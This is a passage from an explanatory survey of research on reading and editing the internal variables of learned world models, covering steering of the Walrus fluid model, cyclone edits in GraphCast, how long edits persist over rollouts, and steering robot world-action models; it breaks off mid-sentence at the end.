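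Zheng and colleagues try to separate the variables without labels by rotating the latent state until each latent number affects as few observed quantities as possible. For example, the cup's position affects some pixels and the knife's position affects others, so a latent number that mixes the two positions affects both sets. They prove that this method recovers the individual variables, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and the effects don't cancel out. One variable's set may contain another's, so the proof allows for a variable such as lighting that affects every pixel.

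The first condition can fail in an ordinary scene. If a ball can roll anywhere in the picture, its horizontal and vertical positions both affect every pixel, and the method cannot separate them using raw pixels alone. It also needs a representation that already recovers the variables up to a linear mixture, which is itself difficult to obtain. On rendered scenes, it separated the variables about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels. Zheng and colleagues haven't yet tried it on a physical robot, and someone would still have to work out which recovered variable represents the cup.

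### Good scores from inaccurate dynamics

A model also has to update its variables correctly over time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. The next latent state it predicts must match the one it gets by encoding what actually happens next, and two different physical states must never share a latent state. The first condition resembles Peper and colleagues' equation, but applies to the whole latent state instead of a physical reading taken from it.

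One study tested DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on three simple simulated tasks: a pendulum, a pole hinged to a moving cart, and a two-joint arm. The researchers ran a rollout from a real observation and compared the result with the encoding of what actually happened. They call the R² of this comparison latent rollout consistency. None of the models solved its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully.

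TD-MPC2 is the clearest case of a model solving a task despite inconsistent predictions. On the cart task, its consistency after 10 steps was 97 per cent when it received the true physical state and 30 per cent when it received pixels, yet it solved the task either way. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then removed the parts of the model that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with the predicted dynamics alone. Performance from pixels collapsed on the cart and pendulum tasks, because the removed parts had been making up for bad predictions. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, reward and consistency were essentially uncorrelated.

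This matters for programming because an edit relies on the model's existing dynamics. If the model already predicts the wrong path for an unedited pole, setting the pole's speed exactly will not correct the path, and a high score on the task would not reveal the problem.

Inaccurate velocities were part of the problem. The models represented positions accurately whether they received pixels or the true state, but those trained on pixels represented velocities much less accurately. Speed is easy to read from V-JEPA 2, but that model received 16 frames of each clip, while TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received 3. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider supplied the true velocities at the start, TD-MPC2's consistency after 10 steps rose from 30 to 81 per cent. DreamerV3 got worse, perhaps because of where the velocities entered the model.

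LeWorldModel also failed when no information was missing. In a further experiment, it received the true state of the cart and pole, scrambled by one or more reversible layers that preserve all the information. It solved the task with one layer but failed with two.

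## Changing the physics in Walrus, a simulation model

Engineers usually predict how a fluid will move by running a numerical solver, a program that steps the equations of motion forward in time. To see the same flow in a thicker liquid, they change one number, the viscosity, and run the program again. Walrus is a neural network trained on the output of such programs. It is a good test of the argument for programmable models because a solver can calculate the correct result of an edit.

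### What Walrus takes in and puts out

Polymathic AI developed Walrus, a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters. *Sparse probes and murky physics* (Rosenfeld and Sonnewald, 2026) reports that Walrus was trained on nineteen kinds of simulation, from astrophysics and acoustics to ordinary fluids. The model takes a short series of snapshots (six in the paper's tests) and predicts the next one. Each snapshot is a grid of physical quantities, so anyone can measure the output directly.

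Most of the steering experiments use shear flow, in which layers of fluid slide past each other in opposite directions and can roll up into vortices where they meet. A snapshot records the velocity u, the pressure p and the concentration s of a tracer, which behaves like dye in the fluid. The solver uses these equations:

∂u/∂t = −u·∇u − ∇p + νΔu

∂s/∂t = −u·∇s + DΔs

∇·u = 0

In the first equation, the fluid carries its own motion along, pressure pushes it, and the viscosity ν smooths it. In the second, the fluid carries the dye, and the diffusivity D blurs it. The third keeps the fluid from piling up or thinning out. The dye does not appear in the first equation, so it does not affect the flow. *The Well* (2024), which describes the collection that supplied most of Walrus's training data, calls the dye a "passive tracer".

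*Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that large models of this type usually receive past states instead of constants such as ν and D. An engineer therefore has no viscosity setting to change and would have to find a substitute inside the network.

### Finding a direction

In *Physics Steering*, Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) looked for such substitutes in Walrus, which all five had helped to develop. They recorded the activations in the last of Walrus's 40 blocks, just before the decoder, and normalised them. As in the example of fast and slow balls, they then made each steering vector by subtracting the average for one group of simulations, such as smooth flows, from the average for a contrasting group, such as flows with vortices. While Walrus predicted a new simulation, they added or subtracted the vector at strength α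 at every step of the rollout, then rescaled the activations to their original length. One version of the vector kept a separate value for every position in the grid, and another averaged over positions.

Doubling α does not double the edit, because of the rescaling. Suppose the activations are (1, 0) and the vector is (0, 1). At α = 0.5, the sum is (1, 0.5), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45). At α = 1, the result is (0.71, 0.71). The part along the vector grows from 0.45 to 0.71, a factor of about 1.6.

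### Vortices, diffusion and the pace of time

Subtracting the vortex vector from a flow with two large vortices made them fade until the flow was smooth. Walrus predicts the change from one snapshot to the next, so an edit that merely pushed all changes towards zero could have produced the same result by preserving the smooth starting state. Fear and colleagues therefore also added the vector to a smooth flow. Low strengths produced slight rotation, and strengths of about 0.4 to 0.5 produced well-formed vortices.

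Flows that were further from forming vortices on their own needed stronger steering. In difficult cases, the pressure and one component of the velocity became "completely distorted and unphysical" by the time a vortex appeared. Subtracting the vector that kept positions also inverted the pressure field, although weaker vortices should have flattened it. Averaging over positions avoided this, but produced smaller, less well-formed vortices even at a higher strength.

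For diffusion, the two groups had the same viscosity but different diffusivities. Adding the vector blurred the boundary between dyed and undyed fluid, and subtracting it sharpened the boundary. For the pace of time, one group contained every snapshot from a set of simulations and the other contained only every second snapshot, so everything in the second group appeared to happen twice as fast. Adding this vector made a vortex form earlier in the rollout, and subtracting it delayed the vortex.

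Fear and colleagues ask whether Walrus responds to the vortex edit by simulating the consequences of a realistic disturbance, by simulating altered but consistent physics, or by making its output look more like a vortex. The last possibility is hard to dismiss because the researchers add the vector at the final block, which is followed only by the decoder, so the vector acts almost directly on the predicted snapshot. The other blocks process the change only when the prediction is fed back as input, and the researchers then add the vector again.

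### Transfer to other systems

They also tried vectors from shear flow on three other systems. In a fluid heated from below, adding the position-averaged vortex vector made convection start earlier and grow larger, but also changed the pressure drastically. Adding or subtracting the version that kept positions increased convection in both cases. In a gas with shock waves, the vortex vector produced more rotation, mainly along the shocks, where real vortices tend to form. The time vector made the shocks move faster, but also created rotation beside one of them.

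The most surprising result came from a simulation of two chemicals that react and spread. The simulation has no moving fluid, so vorticity has no meaning there. Yet the vortex vector turned small travelling spots into spirals, like those the same chemical system forms under other settings. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation. That would be interesting, but it weakens the case that the vector sets vorticity, a quantity with a definite value at each point in a fluid. The vector could instead represent spiral shapes, which would explain the result equally well.

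### How much did the edit change?

Fear and colleagues present their results as images, without error measurements or success rates. They do not tie α to a physical amount, so nobody can tell what diffusivity a strength of 0.1 corresponds to. The test of effect is therefore incomplete, because the output moves in the expected direction but by an unknown amount.

The simulations behind the vectors suggest what the right amounts might be.

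| Edit | Difference between the two groups | Matching solver run |
|---|---|---|
| Vortices | Vortices present or absent, with overlapping viscosities | None that changes a single constant |
| Diffusion | Diffusivity of 0.0001 against 0.000002 | Same starting state, with D 50 times higher |
| Pace of time | Every second snapshot against every snapshot | Same run, read at twice the frame number |

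The time edit would be the easiest to check. If it doubled the pace, frame 12 of the steered rollout should match frame 24 of the ordinary simulation. The diffusion edit is simple to check in still fluid, where the width of a blurred boundary grows in proportion to √(Dt), so a diffusivity 50 times higher should make the boundary about seven times as wide. In a moving fluid, checking the edit requires running the solver with the higher diffusivity.

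The diffusion edit fails the test of specificity. Changing D in the solver cannot alter the velocity or the pressure, because the dye does not affect the flow. But adding the diffusion vector in Walrus also smoothed differences in velocity and spread out the areas of low pressure. Fear and colleagues see such coordinated changes as encouraging signs of physical consistency, but here they are side effects and look more like the result of a change in viscosity. Walrus may represent the two kinds of smoothing together, or the averages may have picked up other differences between the simulations.

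Fear and colleagues did not test readability, meaning whether their vectors could measure vorticity or diffusivity in a new flow. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald came closer. They trained an SAE on a middle block of Walrus and compared the SAE's 22,528 features with enstrophy, the measure of swirling that Modgil also used. The best feature had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over one simulation. However, about 10 per cent of all features passed the significance threshold, and similar activation patterns in two simulations diverged as the flows developed. They found no stable match between features and familiar physical quantities.

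Whether the effect persists after the edit stops is also untested. Some steered rollouts ran to frame 64, but the edit was active at every step. The transfer results are promising for generality, but they cannot establish it without a correct answer to compare against for each new system.

### Mass and energy

Fear and colleagues did not report whether steered flows conserved mass or obeyed the rules for energy. Some of these checks don't need a solver. In shear flow, the same amount of fluid must enter and leave every small region, which can be checked from the velocities. The total amount of dye must also stay constant, however much it spreads. Kinetic energy should only fall, because viscosity turns it into heat and nothing drives the flow. If a steered flow gained kinetic energy while forming a vortex, the edit would have added energy with no physical source. *LAWFUL* (2026) proposes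 a similar standard for interpretability, judging a model's internal computation against a known physical law.

*The Objective Decides* (Liao and Cao, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that finding an energy variable and holding it fixed would enforce such rules. In Poseidon-B, another pretrained fluid model, a linear probe could read kinetic energy with an R² of 0.92. But when Liao and Cao replaced the value along the probe's direction with the value from another flow, the change in the prediction had almost no correlation (0.06) with the difference in energy. A model that already has the velocity everywhere can predict the next state without using the total energy. They edited only one direction, so other copies of the variable may have hidden some of its influence.

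### Strengthening a hurricane

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) did check the physics of its edits to GraphCast, Google DeepMind's weather model. MacMillan and Ouellette trained SAEs on the model's activations and found a feature that responded to tropical cyclones. It detected them with an F1 score of 0.48, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cyclones and false alarms. The best single neuron scored 0.01, so individual neurons would not make good controls for cyclones in this model.

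They then ran a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida in 40 steps, multiplying the feature's activation by 1 + γ at each step. Unlike the vector in Walrus, this edit has no effect where the feature is inactive, so it can strengthen a storm without adding one to a calm sea. Positive values of γ strengthened Ida and negative values weakened it. The storm kept roughly the same path and weakened over land, except at the largest setting, γ = 0.5, where it grew without physical limit.

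To check whether the altered storms made sense, MacMillan and Ouellette tested the conservation of mass and the vertical balance between pressure and gravity. Both held approximately for most settings. They also tested a balance of forces around the eye:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + fv

The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the eye and g is gravity. The right side adds the outward centrifugal force on air moving at speed v to the Coriolis force, which comes from the Earth's rotation and is proportional to f. For example, if the wind 50 kilometres from Ida's eye rose from 50 to 55 metres per second, the inward push would have to grow by about 20 per cent. At intermediate settings, wind and pressure changed together as the equation requires.

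This is much better evidence than a realistic picture, since a cosmetic change to the wind would have upset the balance. But many storms of different strengths satisfy the same equation, so it doesn't determine which one a given γ should produce. MacMillan and Ouellette also note that later parts of GraphCast may have corrected the edit, so the balance may not come from the feature itself. They compared the altered forecasts with the historical record of Ida, but did not run a numerical weather model of a stronger or weaker Ida.

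Results were less orderly in Microsoft's Aurora, a weather model adapted to forecast air pollution. In *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) found that removing a single SAE feature changed the predicted levels of ozone, nitrogen dioxide and other pollutants at once. The changes followed no identifiable chemical process, although real pollutants do react with each other. Aurora's ordinary forecasts already included negative concentrations, which are impossible, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the edit or from the model itself.

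### Running the solver alongside

None of these steering studies compared a steered prediction with a solver run under the changed conditions. For diffusion in Walrus, the comparison could go like this:

1. Run the solver twice from the same state, with the original diffusivity and with the new one.
2. Run Walrus from that state, with and without the edit.
3. Use some of the simulations to find the strength at which the steered dye best matches the solver's changed run, then fix that strength.
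4. On new simulations, compare the dye with the solver's changed run, and check that velocity and pressure match Walrus's unsteered prediction.

Walrus also makes errors without any steering. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald found that its one-step predictions looked almost perfect but had too little energy in medium-sized structures and too much in small ones. Diffusion mainly removes small structures, so these errors could hide the effect of an edit or be mistaken for it. A fair benchmark would be Walrus's unsteered error when given snapshots from a simulation with the new diffusivity. If the error with steering were much larger, the edit would be the cause.

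A solver is an approximation too. *The Symbol of the Surrogate* (2026) warns that a network trained on one solver's output can learn that solver's numerical quirks along with the physics, and will score well if the test data come from the same solver. Comparing the network with a second solver, or with a much finer grid, would help to separate the quirks from the physics.

Chen and colleagues have done something close to this with a network designed for the purpose. Its encoder summarises one simulation in a few numbers, and its decoder uses them to predict another simulation of the same system from a different starting state. The numbers must therefore describe what the two simulations share, such as their viscosity. For flow past a cylinder, one number was enough, and it moved steadily in one direction as viscosity increased, although the training data had no viscosity labels. Moving this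 number away from the encoder's value increased the prediction error against the reference simulation, and the best value stayed about the same for longer rollouts. An engineer could plot viscosity against the internal number in that network, but nobody has yet done the same for a steering strength in Walrus.

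## Whether a change lasts when a model predicts many steps ahead

In the Walrus experiments, the researchers added the steering vector at every step, so the results don't show whether the change would have lasted if they had stopped. Whether a change lasts matters most when a robot plans with a world model, because the robot chooses actions by the final state the model predicts for each. If an engineer doubles a ball's speed inside the model but the change fades after a few steps, the robot will reach for the ball in the wrong place.

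### How an edit can fade

Suppose each step keeps 90 per cent of an edit. The share left after ten steps is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

or about 35 per cent, and after 24 steps it is 8 per cent. If the edit raised a ball's speed by 10 centimetres per second and each step lasts a second, then after ten steps the ball is only 3.5 centimetres per second faster than it would have been. Its extra distance is 10 + 9 + 8.1 and so on, which comes to 65 centimetres instead of 100. The change in speed has mostly gone, but the ball is still well ahead. A test of persistence therefore has to state which quantity should last.

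*RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition for this kind of decay. If every step shrinks small differences between the edited and unedited states by at least a fixed factor, the effect of a small edit shrinks geometrically. Trained models don't necessarily meet this condition. A step can enlarge the difference or turn it into a change in another variable.

A model could lose an edit in several ways, such as by recalculating the variable from other evidence. A model that receives the last four frames can calculate a ball's speed from the ball's positions, and it will get the old speed unless the edit also changed the frames. Othello-GPT did something similar between layers when it restored the original colour of an edited disc.

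The model may also hold a second copy of the variable. If the next step averages an edited copy of 20 centimetres per second with an unedited copy of 10, the result is 15, so one step removes half of the edit. Finally, an edit can create activations unlike any from training, which the next step may not update correctly.

### Edits to Atari and Push-T models

Two studies edited small world models but did not follow the edit through a rollout. Zhang used probes to read object positions from two models of Atari games, IRIS and DIAMOND, and also tried to change what one of them predicted. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND generates each frame by gradually removing noise from a random image. The best linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout reached an R² of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, but for its vertical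 position they reached less than 0.6.

Zhang then shifted the activations in layer 5 of IRIS along each probe's direction and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. Larger shifts produced larger changes (correlation about 0.97), and Zhang concludes that the model uses these representations. This is weak evidence, because a larger disturbance in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and the paper reports no comparison with random directions. The measure also can't distinguish a ball that moves left from one that moves right.

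Shifting the paddle's position changed the predictions about 16 times as much as shifting the ball's. But a linear probe can read the paddle's position from the raw pixels almost perfectly, so it is not a "learned" variable under Li and colleagues' definition. The ball's position is a better candidate, since a linear probe could not read it from the raw pixels at all.

In an informal blog post, *A weekend trying to teleport objects in Yann LeCun's world model*, orikabeli edited LeWorldModel on Push-T, a simulated task in which a round arm pushes a T-shaped block. The blogger measured where objects went after each edit on ten frames, using small networks trained to read positions from the encoder's output. The blogger then compared how far the intended variable moved with how far everything else moved, a ratio called selectivity.

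- Steering along a ridge probe's weights moved the arm smoothly, by 60 to 340 pixels. The difference of averages did worse, although it had beaten the linear probe in *AxBench*.
- Patching in activations from another frame moved the arm to the left with a selectivity of about 5.5, but only when the block had the same angle in both frames.
- Fixing the values of SAE features failed. Of the five features most closely associated with the block's vertical position, only two mainly tracked it.

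None of the three methods moved the block without also moving the arm. orikabeli argues that the encoder never had to separate the two because the block moves only when the arm pushes it. This explanation is plausible but untested. One could test it properly by retraining the encoder on frames in which the arm and block are placed independently.

orikabeli edited only the encoder and left the predictor alone, so we don't know whether the arm would have stayed in its new place. Speed would be harder to edit than position. The encoder sees one frame at a time, and information about speed appears only in the predictor, which receives three. Anyone who wanted to set the speed would have to edit the predictor or change several frames consistently.

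### Good readings and wrong predictions

An exact edit still depends on the model's dynamics, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found to be unreliable. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measures a closely related problem, the difference between what an action does in the environment and what the model predicts it will do. The interventions are ordinary actions, such as a pulse from one of a simulated robot's motors, and not edits to activations.

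A gap could come from a bad probe instead of a bad prediction, so Vakalis tested each model in three stages:

1. Check that a linear probe can read the quantity from the model's encodings of real frames.
2. Carry out different actions in the simulator, encode the real outcomes, and check that a probe can detect the difference the actions made.
3. Let the model predict five steps under the same actions, apply the same probe to the result, and compare the predicted effects with the real ones.

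The third result counts only if the model passes the first two tests. Vakalis ran all three on LeWorldModel and on PreJEPA, a predictor built on a frozen image encoder. The tasks were Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose speed the probe had to read, and Finger Spin, in which a simulated finger spins a hinged object. The table gives R² scores. A score below zero in the last column means the model did worse than a prediction of no effect.

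| Task and model | Reading the current speed | Reading effects from real outcomes | Effects in the model's own rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.58 to 0.61 | 0.13 to 0.20 | −6.3 to −3.4 |
| Cheetah, PreJEPA (5 versions) | passed | about 0.39 | −0.005 to 0.064 |
| Finger Spin, LeWorldModel (3 versions) | 0.54 to 0.56 | 0.73 to 0.79 | −0.87, 0.29 and 0.37 |

All 11 versions predicted the effects reliably less accurately than the probe could read them from real outcomes. LeWorldModel's result on Cheetah is the most dramatic, but the probe there explained only a fifth or less of the variation in the real effects. Finger Spin gives better evidence of a gap because the probe worked well on that task. Only one of the three versions there did worse than predicting no effect, so the severity varies even between versions of the same model.

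Vakalis describes LeWorldModel's failure on Cheetah as "rotation with excess gain". The predicted change in the latent state was close to the real one overall (cosine similarity 0.85 to 0.89), but the part that affected the runner's speed had almost no relation to the real effect and was 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

Suppose two motor pulses change the speed by +1 and −1, but the model predicts +2 for both. As a vector, the predicted effects (2, 2) are perpendicular to the real effects (1, −1) and twice as long. The squared errors are 1 and 9, for a total of 10, whereas predicting no effect would give a total of 2. The R² is therefore 1 − 10/2 = −4, which is within the range in the table. PreJEPA failed differently, by predicting almost no effect. Vakalis describes these errors but does not identify their causes.

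Standard scores would not have revealed the problem. The error in predicted reward was small for all five sizes of TD-MPC2 on Cheetah, but performance fell as predictions of physical quantities got worse. The largest model had one of the smallest reward errors but the worst physical predictions, and its performance collapsed. LeWorldModel had less than half of TD-MPC2's error on this broader physical measure, but it still predicted the effects of particular actions very poorly.

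### Editing once and letting the model continue

Yao and colleagues tested activation edits in three world models: DIAMOND, DreamerV3 and STORM, which combines randomly sampled latent states with a transformer. The tasks were Crafter, a survival game on a map of tiles; Cartpole, a task of balancing a pole on a cart; and CoinRun, a platform game. Each model made four ordinary predictions, a fifth with one edit, and then eight more without editing.

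The researchers compared every predicted frame with the real one and gave it a score from 0 to 100, such as the overlap between the predicted and real pole. The gain from an edit after h further steps is

gain(h) = score with the edit − score without it

The immediate gain is gain(0), and the sustained gain is the average of gain(1) through gain(8). Both rollouts used the same actions and random noise.

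To find out how much an edit could achieve, Yao and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the ones it would have computed from real observations. This reference patching requires knowing the right answer, so it isn't a practical control. In one CoinRun example, it raised STORM's accuracy on terrain from 72.2 to 96.4 per cent. Eight steps later, accuracy was 70.0 per cent with the edit and 61.3 per cent without it. The gain had fallen from 24.2 percentage points to 8.7, equivalent to keeping about 88 per cent of it at each step.

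They chose that example because it showed a clear repair followed by a decline. The averages are more varied. The last column gives the result for the best of ten practical editing methods, which had to estimate the correction without seeing the reference activations.

| Model and task | Reference patching: immediate gain | Sustained gain | Gain at step 8 | Best practical method: sustained gain |
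|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAMOND, Crafter | 15.2 | 10.8 | 8.0 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, Cartpole | 6.0 | 9.0 | 12.7 | 0.3 |
| DIAMOND, CoinRun | 7.6 | 4.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| DreamerV3, Crafter | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| DreamerV3, Cartpole | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| DreamerV3, CoinRun | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| STORM, Crafter | 8.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| STORM, Cartpole | 12.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.7 |
| STORM, CoinRun | 6.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

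Reference patching had a positive sustained gain in all nine cases, so a single edit can have a lasting benefit. In six cases the gain was smaller at step 8 than at the start. In DIAMOND's Cartpole model the gain doubled, perhaps because the unedited prediction drifted further from the real pole at every step, so correcting it early helped more.

The practical methods did much worse, and many of their effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Steering with probes was the best of them in four cases and LoReFT in two, including the only case in which a practical method beat reference patching. The probes had some advantage because the researchers fitted them to quantities similar to those in the test.

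Further controls showed that edits failed for different reasons. In DIAMOND's Crafter model, LoReFT's edits were too small, since even the reference correction achieved little when the researchers shrank it to the same size. In DreamerV3's Crafter model, an edit based on principal components pointed in the wrong direction, since the reference correction still helped at the same size. Of 90 combinations of model, task and method, 68 did worse on new test data than on the data used to choose their settings, and 25 went from helping to doing harm. The methods had only 15 to 36 training examples per task, so more data might improve them considerably.

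The goal of all these edits was to bring a prediction closer to what really happened. Someone who wants to double a ball's speed has no real observation of the faster ball to copy, so reference patching doesn't show how well a model would follow a hypothetical change.

### Where the change goes after the first step

To find out what made an edit last, Yao and colleagues restored one part of the model's state to its unedited value after the first step, then measured the gain that remained over steps 9 to 24. The answer depended on the model's design. In DIAMOND's Cartpole model, reference patching produced a gain of 12.9 points over those later steps. Restoring the newest generated frame removed this gain, while restoring the three frames before it left 12.0 points. The edit lasted because it had changed a frame that the model then used as input.

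In DreamerV3's Cartpole model, restoring the memory reduced LoReFT's later gain from 4.8 points to 0.2, while restoring the randomly sampled part of the state made almost no difference. The edit had entered through the sampled part and moved into the memory at the next step. In STORM, restoring either part removed roughly half of the gain from reference patching. Editing only one part of STORM's state could therefore leave old information in the other.

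The best place to read a variable may not be the place where an edit to it lasts. In a separate check on DreamerV3, Vakalis could reliably read the current quantities from the probabilities used for the random draw, but not from the memory or the draw itself. The two studies used different probes and tests, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, provide the best example of a hypothetical change that lasts. They trained a small recurrent model on two objects that move and collide in a simulated box. Its training data included pairs of runs that were identical until one object's velocity changed. The edit is

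z′ = z + Uc

where z is the model's state of 192 numbers, U contains four directions, and c says how far to move along each. A linear formula calculates c from the objects' current positions and velocities and the requested change. The researchers edited the model once, let it predict 12 further steps, and compared the result with the simulator.

Four directions were enough, but one or two were not. In three newly trained copies, between 71 and 100 per cent of edits met all the criteria, depending on the copy and on whether the objects collided. Two of the three copies passed overall. Random edits of the same size and edits aimed at the wrong object failed. The four directions could also change both components of an object's velocity at once, although the researchers had found them using changes to one component at a time.

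Only about 2 to 3 per cent of the edit's influence stayed in the four directions after one step. The rest spread through the other dimensions, yet the objects kept following the intended paths. Measuring the predicted object is therefore a safer test of persistence than measuring only the original directions, which would have wrongly suggested that the edit had almost vanished.

Edits to position worked less well than edits to velocity. They passed the basic accuracy test, but so did random edits and no edit at all. The position edits also failed the specificity test. The success with velocity is limited to one small model that received numerical positions and velocities as input. When Yao and colleagues adapted the method to their image-based models, its sustained gains ranged from −0.1 to 1.1 points.

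### Drifting back to familiar states

An edit that takes a model outside its training data may fail without any obvious sign. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied Dreamer-style models on four simulated control tasks. They ran 50-step rollouts from familiar and unfamiliar latent states and compared the predicted body positions with those from a simulator. To estimate the model's uncertainty, they trained five extra predictors and measured how much these disagreed.

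For unfamiliar starting states, disagreement was high at first but quickly fell to the level of familiar ones, while the error in the predicted positions kept growing. Berger and colleagues suggest that the rollouts drifted towards familiar parts of the latent space, whether or not the real robot would have gone there. The models also overestimated future rewards, possibly because the robot was doing well in most of the familiar states. The evidence for the drift comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of the rollouts, and the researchers call it an observation rather than a definitive finding.

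They did not edit any activations, but a large edit could have the same problem. Suppose an engineer sets a robot's speed far above anything in the training data. The predicted speed might return to an ordinary value within a few steps, and the prediction might then continue smoothly, with low uncertainty. Someone looking only at the video or the uncertainty estimate could miss that the edit had been lost.

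Vakalis also found that disagreement was most useful in familiar conditions. Disagreement among the five PreJEPA models had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the actual prediction error when the actions came from a trained policy, but only 0.03 when they were random. Adding a measure of distance from the training data helped slightly within PreJEPA, but the same formula ranked errors slightly worse than disagreement alone for TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel.

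### Ways to make a change last

The simplest remedy for a fading edit is to repeat it. If each step keeps 90 per cent of the edit, adding back the missing tenth each time holds the change constant. Adding the full edit each time overshoots, giving 1.9 times the intended change after the second edit, 2.7 times after the third, and eventually close to 10 times. The right correction therefore depends on how fast the edit fades, which varies between models and tasks. Any side effects may also build up.

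A more basic difficulty is that some variables should change. A ball should slow down through friction and reverse when it hits a wall, but an edit that keeps restoring its original velocity would prevent both. The edit needs the right value at every step, as the repair to TaxiGPT needed the taxi's true position after every move. Feedback steering in robotics adjusts the correction as the model runs. A system that keeps its state in ordinary code doesn't need to restore the value inside a network.

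Another remedy is to train the edit on its later effects. Yao and colleagues' Delayed LoReFT, a version of LoReFT, runs the unchanged world model for four steps after the edit and learns from the errors in those later frames. Training takes more computation because every update requires several predictions. The sustained gain improved in five of nine cases, most clearly in DIAMOND's Cartpole model, where it rose from 0.3 to 3.2 points. In DIAMOND's CoinRun model, however, the immediate gain fell from 0.7 to −8.7 and the sustained gain from 0.4 to −1.2.

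Developers could also train the world model itself on more hypothetical changes. Liu and Chen tested how well models predict what happens when both components of an object's velocity change. The typical error at the end of the rollout was 0.179 for a model trained only on ordinary runs. It fell to 0.130 when the training data included changes to one component, and to 0.050 when the data also included changes to both. For this training, developers need a simulator, or some other source of paired examples, for every kind of change they want the model to follow.

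Using the same random noise in the edited and unedited rollouts is also sometimes useful, though it only makes an edit's effect easier to measure and doesn't make the edit last. Suppose an edit should move a ball forward by 1 centimetre, from 20 to 21. If noise adds 2 centimetres in the unedited rollout and subtracts 2 in the edited one, the ball ends up at 22 and 19, and the edit appears to have moved it backwards. If noise adds 2 in both, the ball ends up at 22 and 23, and the difference is the effect of the edit.

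Ma, Shi and Xu (2026) use this idea in *Twin Rollouts* to test specificity over time. They run a simulator with and without the change to find which parts of each frame the change should affect. If the model's two rollouts differ anywhere else, the model has made an error. The method requires a matching simulator and control over the model's random numbers. It fails when the change moves the camera, because every pixel may then legitimately differ, and this rules out many tests on robots with moving cameras. Ma and colleagues have so far demonstrated the method only in a small grid world.

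## Steering robots through world-action models

A world-action model predicts what a robot's cameras will see and also chooses the robot's movements, so researchers can score an edit by whether the robot completes its task. Developers usually build such a model from a video generator. The main alternative, the vision-language-action model, maps images and an instruction to movements without predicting video. *OpenWAM* (Yu, Yuan et al., 2026) shows that one architecture can generate video and actions together, or generate either one first. Cosmos-Policy, which has two billion parameters, generates both together, while LingBot-VA predicts the video and then infers the actions that would produce it.

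World-action models cope better with some disturbances than with others. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Action Models Generalize Better than VLAs?*, tested LingBot-VA on a simulated two-armed robot. It completed 92 per cent of tasks in ordinary conditions and 81 per cent with noisy images, but only 29 per cent when the researchers moved the main camera and 36 per cent when the arms started in a different position.

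In July 2026, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues tried to recover such losses without retraining (*Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*). They steered Cosmos-Policy, LingBot-VA and DiT4DiT, the last two of which have separate networks for video and action. They ran every test in simulation, using LIBERO-10, a set of ten tasks such as putting two particular objects in a basket. They turned the camera, moved the gripper's starting position or added random noise to the images.

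### Comparing good runs with bad ones

Hong and colleagues first checked whether the activations from good and bad runs differed in a simple way. They compared clean images with noisy ones for noise, and successful runs with failed ones for the camera and gripper. They averaged each run's activations over all positions in the image, subtracted bad from good, and kept the three directions that captured most of the variation in these differences. A linear classifier using all the directions could have separated almost any two groups.

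They then fitted a linear classifier in the three remaining dimensions and calculated its hinge loss:

loss = average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

Here x is a run's position in the three dimensions, w and b are the fitted weights and constant, and y is 1 for a good run and −1 for a bad one. A good run with a score w·x + b of 2 adds nothing to the loss. A score of 0.4 adds 0.6, and a score of −0.5 adds 1.5. A loss of 0 means the classifier separates the groups cleanly, and a loss of about 1 means it does no better than chance.

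In Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, directions separated good runs from bad ones for several disturbances, although they often differed between tasks. LingBot-VA showed little or no separation.

Hong and colleagues don't establish why. Having separate networks for video and action can't be the whole explanation, since DiT4DiT has them too. Training may matter. According to Zhang and colleagues, Cosmos-Policy is a video generator fine-tuned directly on demonstrations of the tasks, whereas LingBot-VA was first trained on 16,000 hours of data from many kinds of robot. Earlier work suggests that fine-tuning for robotics can damage a base model's representations, but testing this explanation would require training one architecture both ways.

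A model might also fail to separate noisy from clean images because it already ignores the noise, which leaves less for steering to fix. This could partly explain the result for LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 59 per cent of noisy runs without steering, compared with 27 per cent for Cosmos-Policy. It doesn't explain the camera results, where both models failed about half the time.

### Adding a fixed direction

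The simpler of the two steering methods, activation addition (ActAdd), adds the difference between two average activations at each layer, as it does in language models. These differences stay the same whether the robot is about to fail or doing well.

Steering helps only within a narrow range of strengths. On noisy images, Cosmos-Policy's success rate was 27 per cent without steering, 51 per cent at a strength of 0.05 and 67 per cent at 0.1. It fell to 33 per cent at 0.15 and to zero at 0.2.

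### WA-LQR, a correction that depends on the error

The second method, WA-LQR, borrows the linear quadratic regulator from control engineering. It works as follows:

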